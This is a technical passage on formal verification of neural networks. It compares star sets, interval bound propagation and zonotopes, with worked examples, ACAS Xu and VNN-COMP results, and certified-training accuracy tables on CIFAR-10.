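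For the 784 pixels, the star set has 784 generators and 1,568 inequalities. To apply a fully connected layer, the analyzer multiplies the anchor and the generators by the weight matrix and adds the biases to the anchor. The inequalities stay the same because they constrain only the coefficients. This matrix multiplication replaces the step that would give ELINA a block with 2^784 vertices. ImageStars are star sets with images in place of vectors, so the analyzer can apply a convolutional filter directly to the anchor image and each generator image.

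At an unstable ReLU, the exact method splits the star set into two copies. The analyzer adds the inequality zi ≥ 0 to one copy. It adds zi ≤ 0 to the other and sets that copy's i-th coordinate to 0. The method never joins the copies, so the result is a union of star sets that contains exactly the reachable outputs. A network with k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k star sets, although the analyzer discards any whose inequalities contradict one another.

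The running network has three unstable ReLUs, which allow eight combinations of active and inactive. Splitting on the first two gives four star sets. Only the one where x3 and x4 are both positive needs another split, because there x8 = 2·x2, which can have either sign. In the other three, x8 equals x3, −x4 or 0, so its sign is known. The analysis ends with five star sets, and a linear program on each confirms that x11 − x12 is at least 1.

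The approximate method keeps a single star set. For each unstable neuron, it adds one coefficient for the ReLU's output and the triangle's three inequalities. On the running network, it bounds x7 by 3 instead of 2, because the triangles alone allow x5 ≤ ½·x3 + 1 and x6 ≤ ½·x4 + 1, so x7 can be as large as x1 + 2. The lower bound is still 0, so the method also proves the property, with x11 − x12 in [1, 4]. AI2's convex hull was tighter because it took x3 and x4 into account together, whereas each triangle relates one ReLU's output only to its own input.

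A third variant, the relaxed star, loosens the enclosure further to save time. According to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), the relaxed star contains the approximate star, which contains the exact one.

### Collision-avoidance networks

Star sets have worked best on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks used to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons in six layers of 50.

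The small number of inputs limits how many star sets the exact method can produce. Each neuron in the first layer cuts the input region along a flat boundary. Fifty cuts divide a five-dimensional region into at most about 2.4 million pieces, but with 50 or more inputs they could produce 2^50, or about 10^15. Later layers cut the pieces further, but each linear program still has only five unknowns.

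In *NNV* (2020), a paper on the star-set tool of the same name, exact analysis checked two safety properties on 45 networks. For each property, it proved 42 networks safe and found violations in the other three. It took 1,371 seconds for the first property and 470 for the second. Approximate analysis took 52 and 19 seconds but left 16 and 13 networks undecided. On the second property, exact analysis was 25 times as fast as Reluplex, an earlier exact verifier that extends a linear-programming algorithm to handle ReLUs.

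The choice of representation greatly affected speed. Urban and Miné report that exact star sets were on average over 70 times as fast on ACAS Xu as an earlier polyhedra-based method from the same group. Another star-set tool, nnenum, later verified all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a laptop.

Other exact methods store the pieces differently. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) records the faces of each polyhedron and how they fit together, and according to Urban and Miné it outperformed exact star sets on ACAS Xu. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) uses vertices again, which are manageable at the start because a five-dimensional box has only 32. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) enumerates the regions of the input space one at a time, so the search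 can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe one. All three methods were tested on ACAS Xu.

Exact analysis can take very long even with five inputs. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) describes an independent implementation of star sets that reached a 48-hour limit on three networks for one property. Tumlin and colleagues tested 20 instances of each of the two properties from the 2020 experiment, with a limit of 900 seconds per instance. The exact method timed out on nine instances of one property and eight of the other. These runs were much slower than those in 2020, so running times seem to depend heavily on the implementation and its settings. The approximate method averaged under a second per instance and proved 19 of the 40, two more than the exact method proved within the time limit.

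### Wide layers in 2025 and 2026

Image networks have many inputs, so star sets lose the advantage they have on networks with few. The approximate method avoids splitting, but it may have to solve two linear programs to find each neuron's range, so a layer of 1,000 neurons can require 2,000 programs. The programs also grow with depth. If an image has 784 free pixels and each of the first two layers has 500 unstable neurons, the linear programs for the third layer have 1,784 unknowns and 4,568 inequalities.

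Tumlin and colleagues measured how running time changes with the size of the input region. On a small network for handwritten digits, a relaxed star method took 6 seconds when pixels could change by 1/255 and 35 seconds when they could change by 8/255, presumably because more neurons became unstable. An implementation of DeepPoly, which does not need linear programs, took about 10 seconds in both cases. Both tools proved all 25 test images robust. On OVAL21, a harder set of 30 problems on convolutional networks, the approximate star method proved none, found ten violations, left 14 undecided and timed out on six.

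Tools now choose among the variants according to the problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the NNV team started with exact or approximate analysis depending on the size of the network and its input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares star sets with other methods in its July 2026 results for 13 tools. Three of these tools are based mainly on star sets: NNV, its Python successor n2v, and nnenum.

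The table compares these three with the two leading tools on 186 problems from ACAS Xu and 180 problems for image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons. A tool can solve a problem by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.

| Tool | Overall place | ACAS Xu, solved | Image classifiers, proved | Image classifiers, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 186 | 25 | 127 |
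| Vibecheck | 2 | 186 | 25 | 127 |
| NNV | 5 | 177 | 0 | 104 |
| n2v | 8 | 118 | 19 | 126 |
| nnenum | 11 | 183 | 21 | 1 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on GPUs and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck combines several techniques, including star sets. On the image classifiers, nnenum proved almost as many properties as the leaders, so a width of 250 does not by itself rule out star sets. But the benchmark allows only about 30 seconds per problem, and its designers trained some of the networks in ways that make verification easier.

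NNV's fifth place reflects more than star sets, because the tool also has a probabilistic mode for networks too large for sound analysis. This mode runs the network on sampled inputs and estimates a set that contains nearly all outputs. Tumlin and colleagues used it on an object detector, and it took about two minutes per property. With at least 99.9% confidence, the estimated set contains the output for a new random input with probability at least 99.9%. The set may still miss some outputs, so the result does not prove the property for every input in the region.

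## Intervals: cheap analysis whose error grows with width and depth

Interval analysis takes less time and memory than polyhedra or octagons because it records no relations between neurons. It stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so a layer of 1,000 neurons needs 2,000 numbers. Researchers who apply intervals to neural networks usually call the method interval bound propagation (IBP).

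### The layer rule

Write each interval as a center c and a radius r, so that it runs from c − r to c + r. For a fully connected layer with weight matrix W and biases b, the new centers and radii are

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An input that can move by r in either direction can raise the weighted sum by |w|·r, whatever the sign of its weight w. The rule adds up these effects as if every input could take its worst value at once. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the analyzer applies it to both ends of the interval and turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

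An ordinary forward pass multiplies by W once in each layer. Interval analysis multiplies once by W and once by |W|, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured a similar ratio in training in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. For a seven-layer convolutional network, one pass through the training images took 30.0 seconds with ordinary training and 54.8 seconds with intervals.

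For a single layer on a box of inputs, the interval rule gives each neuron's exact range, because the inputs vary independently and each bound occurs at a corner of the box. Errors begin in the second layer, whose inputs depend on one another.

### Intervals on the running network

In the running network, both inputs have center 0 and radius 1. The table compares the computed intervals with the true ranges.

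| Variable | Interval analysis | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x3, x4 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x5, x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x7, x9 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x8 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
| x12 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

The first error is in x7 = x5 + x6. Each term can reach 2, but the intervals don't record that they never do so together. To check that x11 > x12, the analyzer subtracts the upper bound of x12 from the lower bound of x11 and gets 1 − 2 = −1. The output intervals overlap, so the check fails.

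Part of this failure is easy to repair. If the analyzer subtracts the outputs before computing bounds, it gets x11 − x12 = x9 + 1, which it bounds by [1, 5]. The property then holds with a margin of 1, which is the true minimum.

The repair does not reduce the error in x7. Suppose the network had a third output x13 = 2·x9 + x10 − 2, and we wanted to prove that x11 > x13. The difference x11 − x13 is 3 − x9, which is at least 1 because x9 never exceeds 2. But intervals allow x9 to reach 4, so their lower bound on the difference is −1, and no cancellation in the last layer removes this error.

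Interval analysis loses precision because it draws a box after every layer. A single box around the output differences would lose no precision in deciding robustness. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a classifier is robust on a region if and only if the smallest such box shows the correct label ahead of every other, but that box is hard to compute.

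### Boxes around rotated boxes

Linear layers are enough to make interval errors grow. Take two layers without ReLUs or biases that both use the matrix

H = (1/√2) · [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

H is the first weight matrix of the running example network, scaled to preserve the length of every vector. Applying H twice gives the identity, so the two layers together return every input unchanged. If both inputs range over [−1, 1], so do both final outputs.

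Interval analysis multiplies the radii by |H|, whose four entries are all 1/√2. The first layer turns radii of 1 into (1 + 1)/√2 = √2, and the second turns those into 2. Each further pair of layers doubles them. After 20 layers the computed radii are 1,024, while the true radii are still 1.

The possible first-layer outputs (y1, y2) form a square standing on one corner, defined by |y1| + |y2| ≤ √2. Either output can reach √2, but only when the other is 0. The interval box also contains the impossible point (√2, √2), which the second layer maps to (2, 0). Excluding that point requires a constraint relating y1 and y2, which the interval domain cannot express.

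Width makes this worse. Repeatedly doubling the same pattern gives a matrix of width 1,024 whose entries are all 1/32 or −1/32, and applying it twice still gives the identity. The absolute values in each row sum to 1,024/32 = 32, so every layer multiplies the interval radii by 32. One neuron can reach 32 after the first layer, but the matrix preserves the sum of squares, which is at most 1,024, so all the other neurons are then 0. The box includes the case where all 1,024 neurons equal 32. After two layers the computed radii are 1,024 times too large, and after ten layers about 10^15 times.

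These matrices widen intervals by a factor of √n per layer at width n, which is the most any length-preserving matrix can do. The identity matrix also preserves lengths, but it doesn't widen intervals. The maximum growth therefore depends on the width, and the weights determine how close a layer comes to it.

Researchers in interval arithmetic have called this problem the wrapping effect since Ramon Moore's work in 1966. Each step rotates the box, and the analysis wraps a larger axis-aligned box around the result. According to *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), rotating two variables by an angle θ multiplies the radii by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is at most √2.

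They also show that the true values can shrink while the intervals grow without limit. Their example, adapted from Moore, is a recurrent layer that applies the same matrix at every time step and adds a new input of size at most ε. The matrix rotates the state by 45 degrees and shortens it to about 0.85 of its length, so the state stays within about 4.7ε of the origin. The interval radii grow by a factor of 1.2 per step and exceed 22,000ε after 50 steps. Bounding the state with a disk avoids this growth, because a rotated disk is still a disk.

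Some networks avoid this effect. In Mamba, a sequence model, each step multiplies each state variable by its own nonnegative number, without mixing the variables. Xie and Alanwar prove that the recurrence therefore adds no error beyond what interval analysis already introduces when computing those multipliers and the new inputs.

### Random weights

The matrices above are special, but untrained networks behave much like them. For a network of linear layers with weight matrices W1, …, WL, Mao and colleagues compare the radii of the smallest output box with those from interval analysis:

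smallest box: |WL ⋯ W1|·r

interval analysis: |WL| ⋯ |W1|·r

The smallest box and interval analysis differ only in when absolute values are taken. When the weight matrices are multiplied, the entry connecting an input to an output is a sum over all the paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights. The smallest box takes the absolute value after adding the paths, so paths with opposite signs can cancel, whereas interval analysis takes the absolute value of each path before adding. In the 2×2 example, the two paths from the first input to the second output contribute ½ and −½, which sum to 0, but interval analysis gives 1.

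Now let two layers have independent random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let n be the number of neurons between them. Each input and output are connected by n paths. The average absolute value of one path is 2/π, so interval analysis gets about 0.64·n. The signed sum behaves like a random walk of n steps, whose average distance from 0 is close to √(2n/π), or 0.80·√n. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the fraction of the interval radius that is real:

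√(π/(2n)) ≈ 1.25/√n.

Mao and colleagues call this fraction tightness. It is 1 when intervals are exact. After two layers with a width of 500, it is about 0.056, so the intervals are 18 times too wide. They prove that tightness falls at least exponentially with depth. Ten linear layers with 500 neurons between each pair have a tightness of at most 0.056^5, which makes the intervals roughly two million times too wide. With ReLUs, the two-layer tightness is about √2 times higher because about half of the neurons are inactive and contribute nothing to the output.

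Shi and colleagues looked at the growth of the intervals themselves. In a ReLU network with random weights, they found that each layer multiplies the average interval width by

(n/2) × (average absolute weight),

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. The factor ½ comes from the ReLU. Standard initialization methods make the weights proportional to 1/√n, to keep ordinary signals at a steady size, and this leaves growth proportional to √n. The table lists averages over 100 random trials on a seven-layer convolutional network. Xavier and Kaiming are two common initialization methods.

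| Inputs per neuron | Xavier (uniform) | Kaiming (uniform) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.30 | 3.20 |
| 576 | 6.00 | 14.70 |
| 1,152 | 8.48 | 20.77 |
| 32,768 | 45.25 | 110.85 |

Four layers with these numbers of inputs, one after another, would widen the intervals about 3,000 times under Xavier initialization.

Smaller initial weights stop the growth. Shi and colleagues draw them with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1 at any width. But Mao and colleagues point out that the true ranges shrink along with the computed ones, so tightness stays the same. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, the new weights are about 18 times smaller than Kaiming's, and the signals shrink accordingly. The method gives training a better starting point, but the analysis still doesn't track relations between neurons.

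### Training against the interval bound

A network's designer can, however, look for weights on which interval analysis works well. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev first trained networks with interval bounds in 2018, and Gowal and colleagues made the method more effective the same year. Such methods are called certified training.

Ordinary training lowers a loss that depends on the differences between the correct output yk and each other output yj at the given image. Certified training replaces each difference with a lower bound mj that interval analysis computes for the whole region around the image:

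loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−mj)), summed over all j ≠ k.

The loss falls as any difference rises, so the loss anywhere in the region is at most its value at the lower bounds, and minimizing that value limits the worst case. In the running network, bounding the outputs separately gives a lower bound of −1 on their difference and a loss of 1.31. Subtracting the outputs first gives a lower bound of 1 and a loss of 0.31, which is exactly the worst case. The interval rule consists of products, sums, absolute values and maxima, so standard gradient methods can minimize this loss on a GPU.

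Early versions of interval training were slow and unstable. At the start of training the intervals are so wide that the loss carries little information about the network, so researchers began with a region of radius zero and enlarged it gradually. Shi and colleagues list earlier methods that needed 2,000 to 3,200 passes through the training set, and they reduced this to 160 with their own initialization, normalization in every layer and two extra penalty terms. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) identifies depth, lack of gradual enlargement and lack of gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) as major causes of instability in pure interval training.

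An inactive ReLU outputs exactly 0, an interval of zero width. Shi and colleagues observed that training therefore favors inactive neurons, and a network with too many of them loses capacity. Normalizing each layer's values counteracts this.

Certified training makes a network's interval bounds tighter. Mao and colleagues measured tightness on a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. Radii of 2/255 and 8/255 allow every color value to change by up to 2 or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust.

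| Training method | Radius | Standard accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | n/a |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | n/a |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
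| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Adversarial training searches each region for an input that the network gets wrong and trains on that input, without computing bounds. COLT trains with tighter relaxations instead of intervals, and its accuracies come from an earlier publication. SABR propagates a smaller box around an input that an attack has found. The tightness values are for very small regions, in which no ReLU is unstable.

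On the network adversarially trained for 2/255, intervals are about 1,000 times too wide. On the network trained with IBP for 8/255, they are nearly exact, but that network classifies only 42.2% of the images correctly.

The drop in accuracy comes from the limits that exact interval analysis places on the signs of the weights. For two linear layers, intervals are exact only if all paths between each input and output have the same sign. Nonnegative weights satisfy this condition, but networks restricted to them perform poorly. Other weights can satisfy it too, but the choice of signs is limited. If all the weights are nonzero and the combined matrix is d by d with no zeros, the signs in one row and one column determine the rest. With d = 100, only 199 of the 10,000 signs can be chosen freely. A network that needs to compare features by adding one and subtracting another has to do so within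 these limits.

Width and depth also affect trained networks differently. Mao and colleagues used intervals to train networks of 3 to 13 layers and found that the share of training images they could certify peaked at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width kept raising that share, though by less and less. Doubling the width had little effect on test images. IBP's certified accuracy rose from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255 and fell from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

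### What interval-friendly networks can compute

Such restricted networks can still represent complicated functions. The ordinary universal approximation theorem, which Albarghouthi recalls in his textbook, states that networks of ReLUs and linear functions can approximate any continuous function. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved an interval version in 2020. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and allows interval analysis to find the function's range on every box to within δ.

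Interval analysis can return different intervals for two networks that compute the same function. For example, |x| equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x). On [−1, 1], both terms have the interval [0, 1], so the analysis returns [0, 2], although the true range is [0, 1]. Suppose another layer then computes 1 − max(0, 1 − y) from this result y. The layer leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, so the network still computes |x| on [−1, 1], but the analysis now returns the exact range, [0, 1].

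The extra layer helps only on the large box. On [−½, ½], the first result has the interval [0, 1], which the extra layer does not change, but the true range is [0, ½]. More layers could fix this box too, but there is always a smaller box with the same problem. The theorem still holds because it allows an error of δ, and on a small enough box an interval twice as wide as the true range is within δ of it.

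Mirman, Baader and Vechev showed in 2022 that an allowance of this kind is unavoidable. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, interval analysis cannot be precise for functions with "points of non-invertibility". The function |x| has one at 0, where it stops decreasing and starts increasing, repeating its earlier values.

When a network with one hidden layer computes |x| on [−h, h], interval analysis gives an output range at least twice as wide as the true one, whatever the weights and however many neurons the layer has. Each hidden neuron, multiplied by its output weight, gives a term that only rises or only falls as x increases. On [−h, 0], |x| falls by h, so the falling terms together must fall by at least h. On [0, h], it rises by h, so the rising terms together must rise by at least h. Interval analysis adds up the widths of all the terms and gets at least 2h, but the true range has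 width h.

Neither theorem shows how well certified training works in practice. Baader and colleagues proved that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it or that it will be reasonably sized. Later work cited by Mao and colleagues extended the theorem to other activation functions and examined how hard such networks are to construct. They also cite a result that interval training reaches the lowest possible interval loss with high probability if the network is wide enough, but a network with that loss need not be highly accurate on new images.

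### Why tighter relaxations can do worse

Although intervals are loose, researchers found that training with tighter bounds often gave worse networks. Shi and colleagues compared IBP with CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter linear bounds on the output early in training. With the same 160 passes through CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average certified accuracy was 33.0% for IBP and 30.3% for CROWN-IBP. In the table of tightness values, COLT also has lower certified accuracy than IBP at 8/255.

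Jovanović and colleagues traced this paradox to the optimization. As Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) summarize the explanation in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimize. For example, a tighter analysis may choose between two lower lines for an unstable ReLU according to its computed range. A tiny change in a weight can switch the choice and make the final bound jump, and the gradient does not reflect such jumps. Interval bounds are loose, but they change continuously with the weights, so a training algorithm can use their gradients to reduce the loss.

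Singh and colleagues write in their 2025 monograph that an imprecise analysis constrains the network too much and lowers its standard accuracy, while a precise one often makes the optimization too complicated to solve well.

The paradox is narrower than it first seemed. COLT beat IBP by more than nine points at 2/255, and tuning explains part of what remains of the paradox. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave each method the same automated search for good training settings. At 2/255, one of their CROWN-IBP networks reached 76.33% standard and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for IBP. At 8/255, IBP still led by about one point in certified accuracy, so the advantage of plain intervals is clearest for large regions.

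The most successful methods since 2022 still use intervals but rely on them less. SABR shrinks the input box, while MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and an adversarial loss, with one number setting the balance. These losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but certification remains sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network. Pure interval training makes networks tighter than they need to be. Mao and colleagues found that shrinking SABR's box raised both standard and certified accuracy until tightness fell below about 0.5.

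### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, adds a teacher to this mixture. It trains a network partly on the interval loss and partly to reproduce, on attacked images, the answers that an adversarially trained teacher gives on the original images. CC-DIST also learns from a teacher, but it matches internal features instead of answers. The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, with a separate network for each radius. The figures for SABR, MTL-IBP, CROWN-IBP and IBP come from the search by Kaulen and colleagues, who list several networks per method, and the others come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

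| Training method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| SABR | 81.96% / 64.11% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |

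AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network here at both radii, but its lead over the next method is under half a point. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as noise because repeated training runs vary by that much. SortNet has the highest certified accuracy overall at 8/255. Its architecture guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change in any input.

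The newer methods have gained about nine points of certified accuracy over plain IBP at 2/255 but almost nothing at 8/255. In 2021, Shi and colleagues had already proved a certified accuracy of 34.97% at 8/255 for their best network, using intervals alone.

Even these figures are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by performance on the test images, which they describe as common practice. When they repeated the search with separate images for tuning, the results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255.

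It is easier to train a network to withstand known attacks than to prove it robust. The adversarially trained teacher for 8/255 classifies 73.55% of the test images correctly and withstands a strong set of attacks on 41.99%, but a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not prove it robust on any of the first ten. The AD-CERT network's standard accuracy is almost 20 points lower and its robustness to attacks about five points lower, but the verifier can prove it robust on nearly all the images where it withstands the attacks.

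For small regions, that verifier has to be far more precise than interval analysis. A complete verifier, which splits a problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, certifies 63.24% accuracy for one MTL-IBP network for 2/255. CROWN, whose linear bounds are already tighter than intervals, certifies only 51.35%. At 8/255 the figures are 35.44% and 34.64%, so case splitting adds little there. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks for 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. When they cut the limit to 100 seconds, the total fell to 208 hours and the same networks still ranked highest.

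## Zonotopes: shared noise symbols in AI2 and DeepZ

Zonotopes are exact for the matrix H, for which interval radii double every two layers. If the inputs are ε1 and ε2, the first layer gives (ε1 + ε2)/√2 and (ε1 − ε2)/√2, and the second turns these back into ε1 and ε2, so the radii are 1 again.

Zonotopes came to neural networks from the analysis of numerical programs. The underlying method, affine arithmetic, had been used in computer graphics since 1993, and Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot described an abstract domain based on it, Taylor1+, in 2009. In a numerical program, almost every floating-point operation adds a small rounding error. An analyzer can give each error its own noise symbol and follow it through later statements, where errors from the same source may cancel. Fluctuat, which Goubault and Putot helped develop, works this way. Urban and Miné report that the avionics industry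 uses it to assess the numerical accuracy of control software. When Gehr and colleagues built AI2 in 2018, they took their zonotopes from Apron, a library of numerical domains.

### Exact results on dense layers

Write the inputs of a layer as x = c + Gε, where c holds the centers, ε the noise symbols, and G one coefficient for each pair of neuron and symbol. A fully connected layer with weights W and biases b then gives

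Wx + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε.

Each choice of values for the noise symbols gives one point before the layer and the exact image of that point after it, so the new zonotope contains exactly the true outputs of the old one. This holds for any W, with or without zeros. The first neuron after an MNIST image adds one row of 784 coefficients, whereas ELINA has to merge the 784 pixels into a block with 2^784 vertices.

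*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a zonotope as the shadow, or projection, of a higher-dimensional cube with one dimension for each noise symbol. A linear layer changes the projection but not the cube. The analyzer never has to list the zonotope's vertices.

For the same reason, zonotopes easily handle the wide layer on which octagons failed. With one noise symbol per input, the sum of the layer's two neurons is 2·ε1, so its upper bound is exactly 2 at any width.

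### Splitting a zonotope at zero

AI2 splits and joins zonotopes at each ReLU, as it does with polyhedra. Polyhedra can represent each half exactly, but half a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, so AI2 has to enclose it in one.

Gehr and colleagues show the effect on a neuron whose input is ½ε1 + ε2 − ½ε3. For the case where the input is at least 0, AI2 restricts ε2 to [0, 1]. The restricted zonotope still contains the point ε1 = −1, ε2 = 0, ε3 = 1, where the input is −1. The join doesn't remove this point, so AI2 cannot prove the output of this ReLU is nonnegative.

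To reduce such losses, AI2 can skip some of the joins and keep a set of up to N zonotopes. When the set exceeds N, AI2 joins the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centers, and repeats this until N remain.

### DeepZ's rule for an unstable neuron

In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), Singh, Gehr and colleagues replaced the split and join with a formula. Their analyzer, DeepZ, handles stable neurons exactly. For an unstable neuron with input x in [l, u], it writes the output y as a multiple λ of x plus a constant and one new noise symbol. Plotted against x, the possible values of y form a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ.

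For any λ between 0 and 1, the line y = λx touches the graph of the ReLU at the origin and never rises above it, so it can serve as the bottom side. The top side is the line y = λx + h, and it must not pass below either end of the graph, (l, 0) or (u, u). This requires h ≥ −λl and h ≥ (1 − λ)u. The first requirement grows with λ and the second shrinks, so the parallelogram is smallest where the two are equal:

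−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

At this slope h = −ul/(u − l). The new noise symbol has to cover this height, half of it above the middle line and half below, so the rule is

y = λx + μ + μ·εnew, where μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The area of the parallelogram is −ul, twice that of the triangle that forms the tightest convex relaxation. The triangle has a horizontal side at y = 0, but the parallelogram extends below it, to y = λl at the left end. A slope of 0 would avoid negative outputs by keeping y in [0, u], but it would also discard all relations between y and the input, as interval analysis does.

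The formula changes only one neuron's expression, so DeepZ can process a layer's neurons in parallel, each in time proportional to the number of noise symbols. Minimizing the area for each neuron does not guarantee the tightest zonotope for the whole layer, but Singh and colleagues judged that minimizing the total volume would take too much computation.

DeepZ has similar rules for the sigmoid and tanh, two S-shaped activation functions, with the slope set to the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u. On [−2, 2] the sigmoid rule gives about 0.5 + 0.105·x + 0.171·εnew, whose range, [0.119, 0.881], is exactly the sigmoid's range on that interval. The ReLU rule does not guarantee an exact range, and the effects can be seen in the running network.

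### Zonotopes on the running network

Let x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2. Since x3 and x4 each range over [−2, 2], DeepZ's rule gives λ = μ = ½ for the first two ReLUs, which add the noise symbols ε3 and ε4.

| Variable | Expression | Range |
|---|---|---|
| x3 | ε1 + ε2 | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | ε1 − ε2 | [−2, 2] |
| x5 | 0.5 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε3 | [−1, 2] |
| x6 | 0.5 + 0.5ε1 − 0.5ε2 + 0.5ε4 | [−1, 2] |
| x7 | 1 + ε1 + 0.5ε3 + 0.5ε4 | [−1, 3] |
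| x8 | ε2 + 0.5ε3 − 0.5ε4 | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | 1.125 + 0.75ε1 + 0.375ε3 + 0.375ε4 + 0.375ε5 | [−0.75, 3] |
| x10 | 0.5 + 0.5ε2 + 0.25ε3 − 0.25ε4 + 0.5ε6 | [−1, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | 2.125 + 0.75ε1 + 0.375ε3 + 0.375ε4 + 0.375ε5 | [0.25, 4] |

The difference between the outputs is at least 0.25, so the analysis proves the property. The analyzer finds this bound by subtracting the two expressions, which cancels all the terms of x10. With interval analysis, someone had to simplify the difference first. Comparing the separate ranges would fail here too, because the range of x11, [−0.25, 5.5], overlaps the range of x12, [−1, 2].

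The upper bound on x7 is 3, compared with 4 for intervals and a true maximum of 2. It is tighter than the interval bound because ε2 cancels when the analyzer adds x5 and x6. The lower bound is −1, which is worse than the interval bound of 0. Each parallelogram allows negative outputs, so x5 can fall to ½·x3 and x6 to ½·x4. Their sum is then x1, which can be −1. Interval analysis gets 0 because it applies max(0, ·) directly to both ends of a range.

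The poor lower bound makes the ReLU on x7 look unstable, although the ReLU never changes the value of x7. DeepZ therefore adds the symbol ε5 and loses more precision. An analyzer that runs intervals alongside zonotopes can avoid this. It intersects [0, 4] with [−1, 3], concludes that x7 lies in [0, 3], and sets x9 = x7. If it also simplifies the output difference to x9 + 1, it gets [1, 4], the same range as the approximate star set.

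The zonotope still narrowly fails to prove the harder property x11 > x13, which intervals also failed to prove, by a margin of 1. The difference x11 − x13 equals 3 − x9, and the zonotope allows x9 to equal 3, so the lower bound is 0, but the proof needs it to be positive.

### Thousands of noise symbols

A zonotope has one coefficient for each pair of a neuron in the current layer and a noise symbol introduced so far. If an image has 784 free pixels and the analysis has found 5,000 unstable ReLUs so far, there are 5,784 symbols. A layer of 1,000 neurons then has about 5.8 million coefficients, which occupy 46 megabytes at eight bytes each. Passing them through another layer of that width takes 5.8 billion multiplications, compared with one million for a single image. With the same number of symbols, a convolutional layer of 20,000 neurons would have 116 million coefficients and occupy almost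 a gigabyte.

These numbers are far below the exponential ones for polyhedra, but they grow with both width and depth. Wider layers have more neurons that can be unstable, and every symbol stays in the expressions of all later layers that depend on it. If each layer adds 500 symbols to the original 784, the tenth layer processes 5,284, almost seven times as many as the first. Larger perturbations also make more neurons unstable. DeepZ's average time on one convolutional network rose from 5 to 17 seconds when the allowed change per pixel went from 0.1 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

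An analyzer can avoid some noise symbols by writing the same function with fewer ReLUs. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives an example from max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image. An older method rewrites max(a, b) as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), which can add three symbols. PyRAT uses ReLU(a − b) + b, which adds at most one.

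### Boxing and absorbing symbols

When the list of noise symbols gets too long, an analyzer can merge symbols. The result is sound if the new zonotope contains the old one. PyRAT merges symbols to stay below a limit that the user can set, which loses some precision.

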